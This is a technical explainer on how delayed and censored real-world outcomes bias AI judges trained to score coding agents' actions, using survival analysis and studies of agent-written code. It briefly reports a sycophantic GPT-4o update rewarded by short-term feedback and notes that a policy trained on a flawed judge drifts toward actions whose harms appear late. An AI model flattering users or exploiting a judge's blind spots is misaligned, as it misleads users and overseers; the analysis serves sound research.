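# Delayed and censored outcomes in training AI judges on real-world results

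## Outcome records, label delay and right-censoring

An AI judge is a model that scores the work of another AI system. An outcome-trained judge learns from real results to take a user's stated goal and an AI system's action and estimate the probability that the outcome will serve the goal. Developers train it on outcome records. Each record contains a goal, an action, the date of the action and, if the outcome is known, the outcome and its date. A bug can surface months after code goes live, so any set of records frozen today includes recent ones whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A judge that treats those records as complete will overrate actions whose benefits appear before their harms. Medical studies have the same problem because they often end before every patient's outcome is known, and most of the terms below come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with it.

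### What a judge does

The judge is similar in form to the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for tuning chatbots to people's ratings. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes a reward model as a fine-tuned language model that assigns one number to each pair of input and output and replaces human feedback during training. An outcome-trained judge has the same form, but its training labels record what happened afterwards instead of someone's immediate opinion.

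Fitting is ordinary supervised learning. For each record the judge emits a probability p, the record supplies a label y (1 if the outcome served the goal, 0 if it did not), and training adjusts the judge to lower the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The formula needs a label y for every row, so when a label has not arrived, somebody has to choose a value for y or leave the row out.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, built a judge, called a critic, for the coding agent OpenHands. The critic starts from a language model with four billion parameters. It reads the trace of one unit of work, from the user's request to the point where the agent signals that it has finished, and predicts success along with 24 behavioural features such as insufficient testing. The success label is the share of the agent's code that remains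 in the version merged into the project's main code. On held-out real interactions, the best critic reached an AUC of 0.69 (the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure; guessing gives 0.5). A critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45. The label captures only an early outcome, because it is fixed at the merge and does not reflect what the code does in the following months.

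Developers can use a judge to score actions and pick the best. Wang and colleagues took eight attempts at each programming task and kept the one with the highest score. On tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, this solved 73.8 percent, against 57.9 percent for a random pick. A judge can also choose which past work goes into the next model's training data, but the gain there was slight. A model fine-tuned on work the judge selected solved 239 of 500 benchmark tasks, while the original model solved 233, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model fine-tuned on work selected by its observed outcome solved 252. Finally, a judge's score can serve as the reward when the policy, the AI system being scored, trains by trial and error. Wang and colleagues propose this use for their judge but did not test it. Flaws in the judge matter most here, because training pushes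 the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

### Why outcomes and not instant ratings

Instant ratings are easy to collect and come without delay, so the case for using outcomes depends on those ratings being misleading, and there is decent evidence that they can be. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model that had made it flattering and too agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, and separately looked at conversations on which users had left feedback. Among the conversations with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline.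 Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it. The link between distortion and higher ratings is a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply like to defer.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct experiment. Participants shopped with the help of one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchase met their requirements, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rates were 64 percent and 23 percent, respectively. However, a language model simulated the outcomes used in training, and buyers in the study learned their results within the session, so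 the experiment did not involve a real delay.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the real outcomes of 5,120 forecasting questions, showing it only what was public at the time of each forecast. They point out that an outcome adds new evidence, whereas a language model acting as judge only rereads what the predictor already had. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score (squared error, lower is better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Their questions had horizons of days to several weeks, all the events had resolved before training began, and they discarded cases they could not resolve with confidence. A developer whose outcomes take six months can use this method only by leaving out the most recent six months of data.

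### One record on a timeline

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a coding agent to speed up a program's invoice export without changing any figures. The agent writes the change, and the maintainers merge it on day 0. The export runs faster and everyone is satisfied. On day 140, a customer reports that invoices in a second currency have been wrong since the merge.

The event is the dated occurrence that the record is meant to capture, which here is the defect report. An event can also be a benefit, such as a goal reached. Latency is the time from the action to when its event enters the records, so it is 140 days, even if the first wrong invoice went out in week two. The training cutoff is the date after which no outcome can enter the judge's labels, and the record's age is the time from the action to that cutoff. The target horizon is the time over which the outcome is meant to count, assumed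 here to be 365 days.

| | Cutoff on day 30 | Cutoff on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Record age | 30 days | 200 days |
| Defect report in the data | No | Yes, dated day 140 |
| What the data establish | Latency is more than 30 days | Latency is 140 days |
| Is the record mature? | No | Yes |

A record is mature once its event has occurred or its age has reached the target horizon. Without the customer's report, this record would have stayed immature until day 365. On day 30, the judge's developers know only that nobody has reported a defect in the change so far. If their software writes "no defect" into the label column at that point, the judge will be trained to rate the change as good.

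The day-200 label can also be wrong if the observation window, the fixed time after an action during which anybody watches for its outcome, is too short. With a 90-day window, the report on day 140 never reaches the record, however late the cutoff. Short windows are common in practice. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares earlier studies of what happens to AI-written code after the merge, including studies that followed the code for at most three weeks, for 30 days and for 90 days. All three windows would have closed before the invoice bug was reported.

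### Censoring and competing events

The record on day 30 is incomplete, but it rules out every latency up to 30 days. A record is right-censored when we know only that the event had not occurred by the time observation stopped. It is called "right" because the unseen part lies to the right on a time axis. For each record, a censored data set holds the time of the event or of the end of observation, whichever came first, and a flag showing which it was.

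In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from the merge until a later commit (a saved set of edits) changed or deleted the line. They treated lines still untouched on December 31, 2025 as right-censored. Although every line had at least five months of follow-up, between 62 and 76 percent of lines were censored when each merged contribution was weighted equally. The percentage depended on whether people, supervised assistants or the autonomous agent Devin had contributed the lines. Their event is any modification, which need not mean a defect, because developers also edit code to extend it.

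Observation can stop because somebody froze the data. This causes the least trouble, since the freeze date has nothing to do with whether a given action was good. Observation can also stop because the user left, which is a bigger problem. If people the agent served badly cancel in the first month, the users who remain on day 140 will make the agent look better than it was. Finally, observation can stop because of a competing event, which is the statistical term for something that makes the awaited event impossible. For example, if the team had deleted the export module on day 60, no customer could have reported its bug on day 140.

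Competing events are common in code. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) tabulated how lines end in 120 software projects. About a quarter disappeared with their whole file or in a bulk edit, which reflects a decision about the module more than about the line. Roughly another fifth went in small local deletions and rewrites, and 46 percent had no event before observation ended. When a competing event removes a line, an analyst can censor the line at that moment to estimate how fast the event of interest occurs in code that still exists, or keep counting it as a line that can no longer have that event to estimate the share of all code that ends that way. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) took the second approach to compare the kinds of maintenance that AI-written and human code receive.

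The two questions are easy to mix up. Gurov meant to study the first, but found that his data-loading code had set up the analysis for the second. A fifth of the lines in his sample had been rewritten, and the analysis kept treating them as deletable for an average of 1,081 days after they had ceased to exist. This made lines with more content appear increasingly safe from removal as they aged, whereas the corrected figures showed their advantage fading.

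The share of all actions usually seems the better target for a judge, because a bug in code deleted by day 60 can't harm the user on day 140. But if the team deleted the code because it was bad, the deletion is an outcome too, and the definition of the event should include it.

### Truncation, and records that stay silent

Right-truncation resembles right-censoring but distorts the data differently. A case enters the data only once its event has occurred, so unresolved cases are missing, whereas under censoring they are recorded with their age. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of estimating the time from first symptoms to death using only people who have already died. Early in an epidemic, people who will take longer to die are still alive and therefore not in the sample, so the sampled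 times are too short.

An incident log includes a change merged 50 days before the log closes only if the change caused a bug that surfaced within those 50 days. The log also doesn't show how many changes caused no incident, so a judge's developers need a second source that lists all the changes to calculate a failure rate.

An analyst can also cause the same bias by discarding censored rows. Gurov did this deliberately by fitting a regression only to the lifetimes of removed lines, which excluded three quarters of the sample. The regression found one significant feature out of fifteen, while a survival model fitted to all the lines found six. For one type of statement, the survival model estimated faster removal but the regression estimated a 77 percent longer lifetime, though that reversal was not statistically significant.

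Even with every action on the list, a record without an event is ambiguous. The event may be late, in which case it will appear with time. The record may be permanently censored because the user left, in which case waiting won't help, but similar records with longer follow-up can supply the missing information. Or the event may never happen because the code is sound, in which case "no event" is the right label but becomes credible only as the record ages. Methods for delay can handle all three cases because some older records cover comparable actions whose results were observed. They can't handle outcomes that are unobservable in principle, such as a data leak that leaves no trace or what the user would have achieved with a different change, because older records lack those outcomes too. They also can't correct falsified outcomes, which arrive on time but are wrong.

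Some labels are missing for reasons other than delay. Only 4 percent of the work units in Wang and colleagues' data have a code-survival label, largely because the researchers could not trace the rest to particular commits, and waiting another year would not fix that. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) studies a simpler case in which every label, good or bad, has a delay D, and the learner sees the label if D is no longer than the window W. The learner therefore knows which labels are missing. Defect records don't provide this information, because nobody reports that a piece of code will never have a defect.

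### Survival function, hazard and delay distribution

Three functions describe how events arrive. Let T be a record's latency in days, with T infinite if the event never occurs. The survival function is the probability that the event is still outstanding at age t:

S(t) = P(T > t).

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given age among records where it has not yet occurred. Counted by the day, it is

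h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

Studies often report a hazard ratio, which is one group's hazard divided by another's. *Will It Survive?* reports a ratio of 0.83 for AI-attributed lines relative to human lines in its main analysis, so an AI-attributed line was about 17 percent less likely to change in the next short interval than a human line that had lasted equally long.

The delay distribution leaves out the actions whose event never comes. Among the others, it gives the probability that the event is on record by age t:

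F(t) = P(T ≤ t | T < ∞).

If π is the share of all actions whose event ever occurs, then S(t) = 1 − πF(t). Suppose 20 percent of an agent's changes eventually produce a defect report, and a quarter of those reports arrive within 30 days. Of 100 changes, 5 have a report by day 30, and 15 of the other 95 will get one later. A change with no report after 30 days therefore still has about a 16 percent chance of getting one, down from 20 percent. Now suppose only 5.6 percent of changes ever produce a report, and 90 percent of those reports arrive within 30 days. About 5 in 100 changes again have a report by day 30, but fewer than one of the other 95 will get one later. The expected day-30 count is about the same in both cases because it depends only on the product of π and F(30). To tell the cases apart, a developer needs older records or an assumption about how long defects take to appear.

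## How long real outcomes of AI actions take to appear

Version-control systems record the date of every change to a program, and open-source projects publish that history. This makes software the easiest field for measuring how long the results of an AI system's actions take to appear. Measured times range from days to years, partly because researchers have counted very different things as the result.

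### Defects can stay hidden for years

The hypothetical invoice bug was discovered after 140 days, which is not unusual for software. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, studied models that predict whether a code change contains a defect. Defects took from one day to over 11 years to discover, with medians typically near or below 90 days, according to the passage quoted in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023).

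If the median delay is 90 days and 20 of every 100 changes eventually produce a defect report, as in the earlier example, then 10 of the 90 changes that still look clean on day 90, or about 11 percent, will get one later.

The true delays are probably longer because the sample is right-truncated, like the sample of epidemic deaths described earlier. The figures also come from 2019, before coding agents were widely used, and agents' mistakes may take more or less time to appear than people's.

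### How soon agent-written code changes

For code written by agents, the best-measured delay is the time until somebody modifies it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman et al., January 2026) tests the "disposable code hypothesis" that maintainers merge agents' code quickly and then soon rewrite or delete it. The worry came from a report by the company GitClear, which found that the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks was rising as AI assistants spread.

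The study covers 2,802 merged pull requests (sets of proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting them) in 215 open-source repositories, 1,470 from agents and 1,332 from people. Rahman and colleagues measured the time from each line's merge to its first modification and censored lines still unmodified on December 31, 2025. Every line had at least five months of follow-up. In the main analysis, they compared agents' lines only with human lines in the same repository and weighted every pull request equally, so that a few very large ones would not determine the result.

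They found no support for the hypothesis. The hazard ratio of 0.83 reported earlier, which favours the agents, is an average over a difference that grew with age. The ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. A study that stopped after two weeks would have found no difference.

The advantage came from the supervised assistants, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, whose combined ratio was 0.76. The autonomous agent Devin had a ratio of 0.95, which is statistically indistinguishable from human code. Some of the advantage may be due to timing, because the supervised assistants' requests had a median merge date of June 18, 2025, compared with April 9 for the human ones. When Rahman and colleagues compared code from the same repository and month, the assistants' ratio was 0.96, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.24, which is too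 wide to confirm the advantage or rule it out.

Among lines that changed, the median time to the first change was 40 days. For whole files it was 10 days, because a file counts as changed when anyone edits any part of it, including parts the agent didn't write. Of the files from agents' pull requests that later changed, a third took more than a month to change. All of these figures exclude code that had not changed by the end of the study, so they also understate how long code lasts. The median for all lines is unknown because most had not changed when follow-up ended.

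A judge's developers would benefit from knowing at merge time which records will resolve quickly. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict whether a file's first change would come within a day, a week, a month or later, using features such as the file's age and recent history. Their best models had a macro F1 score of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for random guessing, so the features were little help in predicting the timing.

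### Why the verdict on Devin depends on the analysis

In their November 2026 re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues examined all 854,139 lines added by the same pull requests, including the third-party and machine-generated code that the first study's main analysis left out. They varied nine measurement choices, such as how to follow a line when the text around it moves, whether to count lines or larger blocks, and whether to compare code across repositories or only within them. They fitted 88 specifications, each a different combination of choices, with 44 for Devin and 44 for the supervised assistants. In each group, 22 specifications compare code across repositories and 22 within them.

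When the analysis treats every line or block as independent, Devin's code was modified significantly sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 across-repository specifications for Devin. When standard errors are clustered by repository, this is true in only 3 of the 22. Clustering leaves the estimated hazard ratios unchanged and affects only their estimated uncertainty.

The independence assumption fails because lines change together. A single commit that reformats a project can modify hundreds of lines, and a statistical model that treats them as independent will count one decision as hundreds of pieces of evidence. Clustering accounts for the fact that lines in the same repository tend to survive or change together. In the model that counts each line once, clustering raised the standard error of Devin's log hazard ratio from 0.008 to 0.38. The hazard ratio was 0.90 either way, but its confidence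 interval widened from 0.88 to 0.91 under independence to 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering. The narrower interval looks like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer, while the wider one is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the authorship labels on the pull requests 500 times and refitted every specification. Neither the count of 15 verdicts nor the count of 3 was higher than shuffled labels produce by chance. Within repositories, none of the 22 clustered specifications showed a difference for Devin. However, only 31 repositories contain both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison could reliably detect only a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. If Devin's code were modified at twice the human rate, this design would probably miss it. The finding for the supervised assistants is more robust. With clustering, their code lasted longer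 in 13 of the 22 specifications across repositories and 11 of the 22 within them, more than chance would explain in both cases.

The same clustering would affect a judge. After Rahman and colleagues removed third-party and generated code, their dataset had 644,177 labelled lines from only 215 repositories. A judge trained on these lines would learn from far fewer independent outcomes than lines, and a test set that shared repositories with the training set would overstate the judge's performance.

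Devin's ratio also depends on how its lines are weighted. One pull request to a project called pdfme holds 41.7 percent of Devin's lines, and less than 5 percent of the lines in that pull request changed during the study. The ratio is 0.90 when each line counts once, 1.19 when each pull request counts once, and 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines counts once. The figure per pull request seems the most relevant to a judge, which scores whole actions, but its interval (0.91 to 1.55) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

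Requiring longer follow-up also changed the estimate, because it changed which pull requests were included. When Rahman and colleagues kept only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, Devin's ratio per line rose from 0.90 to 1.70. This restriction removed 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the huge one. The extra months of observation had almost no effect, since the ratio was 1.72 when they kept the same older pull requests but ignored everything after day 150. Developers who train a judge only on old records should expect a similar shift in what the records represent. Newer tools may have hardly any old records to use. Only 3 of the supervised assistants' 1,055 pull requests had eight months of follow-up.

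### A changed line is not a failed line

These estimates concern modification, and people often modify good code. To find out why the lines had changed, Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify the purpose of 5,303 modifying commits. They then used 618 commits labelled by hand to correct the results for the models' error rates. About a quarter of the commits fixed a defect, and the share was nearly the same for human code, the supervised assistants and Devin. If a judge's developers labelled every modified contribution a failure, most of their failure labels would come from new features, clean-ups and other ordinary work.

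In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin so that they would pass an automated style check. Counting every edit as an event gives 128 modifications, while counting only edits to the structure of the code gives 17. Keyword rules classified the whole commit as defect repair because its message began with "fix", but two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code.

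Early changes can also be part of the original job. Half of the commits in which Devin modified its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 such commits and found that 14 either continued the same feature or fix or were the next in a series of similar pull requests. A judge trained to treat modification within a week as a failure would penalise Devin for completing its work in stages.

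Errors in detecting changes to a line add to the problem. Some tools track a line by its position in the file, so they record a change when somebody inserts text above it or renames the file. In a manual check, only 36 percent of the modifications these tools found were real, compared with 99 percent for a method that tracks the line itself.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict whether a file from an agent's pull request would be modified later. A model using the words in the code reached an AUC of about 0.70, while a simple model using only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months reached 0.78. A judge trained on the same outcome could therefore score well by recognising files that change often, and it would give high marks to poor code in files that people rarely edit.

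An alternative to counting every change to a line of code is to count only repairs. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller followed lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the purpose of each commit that modified or removed one. Agents' lines were modified or removed at about the same rate as human lines in the same repository (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). For corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reversals, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). By day 180, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of human lines.

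The two ratios are compatible because repairs change only a small share of lines, and agents' lines were less likely than human lines to be changed for some other reasons, such as formatting and release management. A judge trained on the label "any change" would learn that agents' code does about as well as human code, while a judge trained on the same history with the label "changed by a repair" would learn that agents' code does worse.

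The strength of the corrective result depends on how commits are classified as repairs. Xia and Miller used rules based on commit messages and file types, with a language model for unclear cases, and checked them against 100 commits labelled by one of the two researchers. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the corrective ratio was 0.68 with labels that relied mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither was statistically significant. The 1.37 deserves more weight because the keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (0.38), while the language models agreed with them about as well as two people did with each other (around 0.7). It seems more likely than not that agents' code needs more repairs, but another equally careful classification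 could overturn that conclusion.

Security failures can be measured by scanner warnings, which are available at once, or by later fixes, which appear only after someone finds the weakness. Xia and Miller ran an automated scanner on every commit and found that, per line of source code, agents' contributions introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as human contributions, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Yet the hazard ratio for later security fixes was 1.20, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.75, so the study could not establish that agents' lines needed more fixes. Perhaps nobody had found the extra weaknesses by the end of the study, or perhaps many of the warnings were false alarms. A year of records isn't enough to separate these explanations. The scanner also misses weaknesses that its fixed rules don't cover.

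### What each follow-up would miss

According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether another pull request fixed the contribution within 30 days. The table lists this event with the others, from the loosest definition to the one closest to actual failure.

| Event | Studied by | Follow-up | Measured timing or frequency | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
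| Anybody edits the file | Rahman and colleagues | 5 to 12 months | Median 10 days, among files edited | Whether the edit concerned the agent's code |
| Somebody changes or deletes the line | Rahman and colleagues | 5 to 12 months | Median 40 days, among lines changed | Faults in lines that nobody edits |
| A new pull request fixes the contribution | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | 3.7% of agents' requests, 2.3% of human ones | Every fix after day 30 |
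| A bug-fixing commit changes the line | Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines by day 180 | Undiscovered bugs, and repairs made elsewhere |
| Somebody discovers a defect | Cabral and colleagues | Over 11 years in the longest case | Medians mostly near or below 90 days | Defects still undiscovered |

Xia and Miller's study followed merged code for up to 13 months, but bugs in code merged in May 2026 had less than a month to appear before the study closed.

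Even with follow-up well past day 140, a record of edits could have mislabelled the change that caused the invoice bug. Somebody would probably have edited the file for an unrelated reason long before the customer complained, which would have ended the file's measured survival time too early. If the maintainers had fixed the bug by adding a currency conversion in another file, the agent's lines would have stayed unchanged, and both line-level studies would have counted them as surviving. Only a defect report linked to the change that caused the bug would have given the judge the right label.

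## How unresolved records are labelled, and the error each rule causes

Even with reliable defect reports, a judge's developers have to decide what to do with recent changes that have no report yet. They can label these unresolved records "no event", drop them, or train only on actions old enough to have reached the target horizon. The first two rules give the judge the wrong probabilities and can make it rank the more harmful of two actions higher. The third avoids this error, but the training data then covers only older agents, users and tasks.

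### Counting unresolved records as "no event"

Developers can apply this rule by accident. If a database stores the number of defect reports for each change, a change with no reports yet has a count of zero, just like a change that will never cause trouble.

Take all records of one kind of action, x, at age a. Let p(x) be the probability that the event ever occurs, and let F(a | x) be the delay distribution, which may now differ between actions. A record carries the label "event" only if the event occurs and has arrived by age a, so

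P(label = "event" | x, a) = p(x) · F(a | x).

With enough data, a judge trained on the log loss described earlier converges on the average label among similar records, so it learns this product instead of p(x). *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) derives the same relation for online advertising, where the event is a conversion, such as a purchase after a click. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, half of the conversions came more than a day after the click, and 13 percent came more than two weeks after it.

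A record labelled "no event" is a fake negative if the event arrives later. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) points out that this error occurs in only one direction, because a negative record can turn positive but a positive one stays positive. Fake negatives can therefore only lower the estimated probability of the event, whereas random labelling mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out.

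### An example in which the judge prefers the worse action

Suppose action A causes harm with probability 0.30, after a mean delay of 300 days, and action B causes harm with probability 0.15, after a mean delay of 20 days. If the delays are exponential, F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/mean). When all the records are 60 days old, the observed harm rates are

A: 0.30 × (1 − e^(−60/300)) ≈ 0.054

B: 0.15 × (1 − e^(−60/20)) ≈ 0.143.

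The judge ranks A above B, even though A is twice as harmful, because 82 percent of A's harms are still to come, compared with 5 percent of B's.

| Record age | Observed harm rate, A | Observed harm rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.9% | 11.7% |
| 60 days | 5.4% | 14.3% |
| 120 days | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| 208 days | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 365 days | 21.1% | 15.0% |
| No limit | 30.0% | 15.0% |

If every record is the same age, the ranking becomes correct at about 208 days, when half of A's harms have arrived. If users instead take both actions at a steady rate and the developers pool all the records, new records keep lowering A's observed harm rate, and the log has to cover about 443 days before the ranking is correct.

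In a growing log, the ranking may never become correct. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide deaths by cases during an epidemic. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) shows that if cases grow exponentially at rate r and the time to death is exponentially distributed with mean T, the observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by 1/(1 + rT). This factor stays constant while the growth continues. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler example, in which reports of deaths lag reports of cases by three weeks and cases double every two weeks, so the observed ratio is too low by a factor of about 2.8.

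Nishiura and colleagues' formula also applies to actions A and B. If the number of actions doubles every 90 days, the pooled harm rates settle at 9.1 percent for A and 13.0 percent for B, and the judge keeps ranking A above B no matter how long the log runs. The ranking eventually corrects itself only if the number of actions takes longer than about 180 days to double. Usage of new AI products often grows fast, so this seems a realistic way for the error to persist.

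### When the late event is a benefit

With the same numbers, the judge makes the opposite mistake when the event is good. Suppose a user wants a program that is easy to extend. A thorough restructuring achieves this with probability 0.30, after a mean delay of 300 days, and a quick patch achieves it with probability 0.15, after a mean delay of 20 days. When the records are 60 days old, the observed success rates are 5.4 percent for the restructuring and 14.3 percent for the patch, so the judge prefers the patch even though it is half as likely to succeed.

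When the event is a harm, an unresolved record looks like a success, so the judge overrates actions whose harms are slow to appear. The judge also underrates actions whose benefits are slow to appear, because an unresolved record looks like a failure when the event is a benefit. Both errors favour actions whose benefits come early and whose harms come late. If developers train a policy on this judge's scores, the policy will take such actions more often.

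In advertising, the benefit can arrive late. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the delay distribution differs between advertisers, has a long tail and can change over time. A system that labelled every click without a recorded sale as a failure would undervalue advertisements for things people take weeks to decide on.

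### When the ranking survives

If all actions have the same delay distribution and the same mix of record ages, the judge underestimates every event probability by the same factor, so it still ranks the actions correctly. This does little damage if developers use the judge only to pick the best of several attempts. It matters more if they use a threshold, because a rule that blocks any change with more than a 10 percent chance of a defect would let through many changes that it should stop.

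When delays differ, the judge ranks A as more harmful than B only if

p(A) / p(B) > F(a | B) / F(a | A).

At 60 days the right-hand side is about 5.2, so the judge ranks the two actions correctly only if A is more than five times as harmful as B. When the more harmful action is also the faster one, the judge ranks them correctly but exaggerates the difference.

Differences in record age can bias a comparison even when the delays are identical. Suppose two coding agents each cause a defect in 20 percent of changes, with a mean delay of 90 days. The older agent's records are 365 days old and the newer agent's are 30 days old. Their observed defect rates are 19.7 percent and 5.7 percent, so the newer agent appears more than three times as safe. Any judge that can recognise the newer agent's style will learn to favour it.

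Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, tested on medical records how much fake negatives affect ranking. They predicted which patients treated for depression would have nausea within three years. To get a dataset with complete follow-up, they used a model to fill in the outcomes of patients who had left early. They then cut short the follow-up of some patients in the training set. When they did this to a random 90 percent of patients, 5,339 of the 10,104 patients with the outcome became fake negatives. The resulting model underestimated the risk, but its AUC on complete test data was still 0.685, compared with 0.690 when they cut short the follow-up of only 10 percent.

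Reps and colleagues recommend keeping such patients in the training data and, if the true outcome rate is known, recalibrating the model afterwards. Applying this advice to an AI judge would be risky. The simulation hardly tested delays that vary with the type of patient, because most of its events had filled-in dates drawn uniformly from the three years, regardless of the patient. Recalibration also usually keeps the order of the scores, so it could raise the harm estimates for both A and B without correcting their ranking.

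### Dropping unresolved records

Dropping unresolved records looks like the cautious choice, since every label that remains is correct. The trouble is that the remaining records are not representative. Let F₁(a) be the probability that an event has been recorded by age a, and F₀(a) the probability that a non-event has been confirmed by then. Among the records of age a that remain, the share with an event is

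p F₁(a) / [p F₁(a) + (1 − p) F₀(a)].

If events and non-events resolve at the same speed, F₁ and F₀ cancel and the share is p, which is correct. With defects, F₀ is zero until the target horizon, because nobody can confirm before then that a change will stay free of defects. The share is then 1, so every recent record left in the data is a defect.

The problem is milder in epidemics because both deaths and recoveries close a case. Narayanan (2020), in *A novel cohort analysis approach to determining the case fatality rate*, compared two simple estimates that agree only once every case has closed. In data from Hubei province in China, deaths divided by closed cases started very high because few patients had recovered yet, while deaths divided by all confirmed cases started low.

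The asymmetry is more severe in software defect predictors. *IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) describes a predictor that holds each new commit in a queue until somebody links a defect to it or a set waiting time passes. A commit can be labelled buggy within days but clean only after the full wait, so the newest labelled examples are all buggy. The wait also produces fake negatives. With the 90-day median delay used earlier, a 90-day wait will label half of the defective commits as clean, at least until somebody finds the defects.

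The next table applies the three rules to the same hypothetical log. The log contains 100 records each of actions A and B. For each action, 25 records have reached the target horizon of 365 days and 75 are 60 days old. Harms after day 365 don't count, so the correct figure for A is 21.1 percent.

| Rule | Harm rate learned for A | Harm rate learned for B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unresolved records as "no event" | 9.4% | 14.4% | A |
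| Drop unresolved records | 32.2% | 40.5% | A |
| Train only on records that have reached day 365 | 21.1% | 15.0% | B |

Dropping unresolved records overstates the harm of both actions, especially B, because more of B's harms have appeared by day 60. The judge still ranks A above B, but its harm probabilities are now too high instead of too low.

Dropping unresolved records also did badly in Reps and colleagues' simulation when they cut short the follow-up of the sickest patients instead of a random group. When they dropped the patients who had not yet had the outcome, the test AUC was 0.675 with 10 percent of patients affected and 0.590 with 90 percent affected. Labelling the same patients "no event" kept the test AUC between 0.677 and 0.685. As the test AUC fell for the model with dropped patients, its training AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.916. Among the sickest patients, only those with the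 outcome remained in the training data, so the model could predict the outcome there by recognising very sick people.

An AI judge could make the same mistake with any feature that marks a record as recent, such as the name of a newly released software library. If the only remaining changes that use the library are defective, the judge will learn to predict defects from its use. A test set built by the same rule would contain the same pattern, so the judge would score well on it.

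### Training only on old records

To avoid this bias, developers have to select records by age alone, leaving out every action younger than the target horizon, including those already known to have failed. Keeping every mature record would be the same as dropping the unresolved ones, because under the definition given earlier, a record is mature once its outcome is known. A 60-day-old change with a defect report, for example, is already mature. In Reps and colleagues' simulation, the models trained only on patients with complete follow-up were generally well calibrated, while the others were poorly calibrated once more than 30 percent of patients had incomplete follow-up.

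Excluding records with incomplete follow-up works if only the training cutoff makes them incomplete. It can fail if the outcome itself cuts follow-up short. Reps and colleagues found signs of this in real heart attack records, where a model trained on all patients outperformed one trained only on patients with complete follow-up. Patients who die of a heart attack have no further follow-up, so a model trained without them predicts heart attacks that people survive. The same problem arises with the badly served users described earlier, who cancel within the first month.

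Waiting also cannot supply outcomes for actions that nobody took. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) gives the example of a bank that can observe repayment only on the loans it grants. The paper shows that the usual guarantees on a model's error do not hold when the additional data come only from accepted applicants. Similarly, a code change that maintainers reject will never have a record of later defects.

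This rule leaves fewer labels to train on, even when those labels are unbiased. In the table above, it discards three-quarters of the log. When Reps and colleagues cut short the follow-up of a random 90 percent of patients, only 6,414 of 64,770 training patients had complete follow-up, and the model trained on them had an AUC of 0.664. A model trained on all the patients, with unresolved ones labelled "no event", had an AUC of 0.685.

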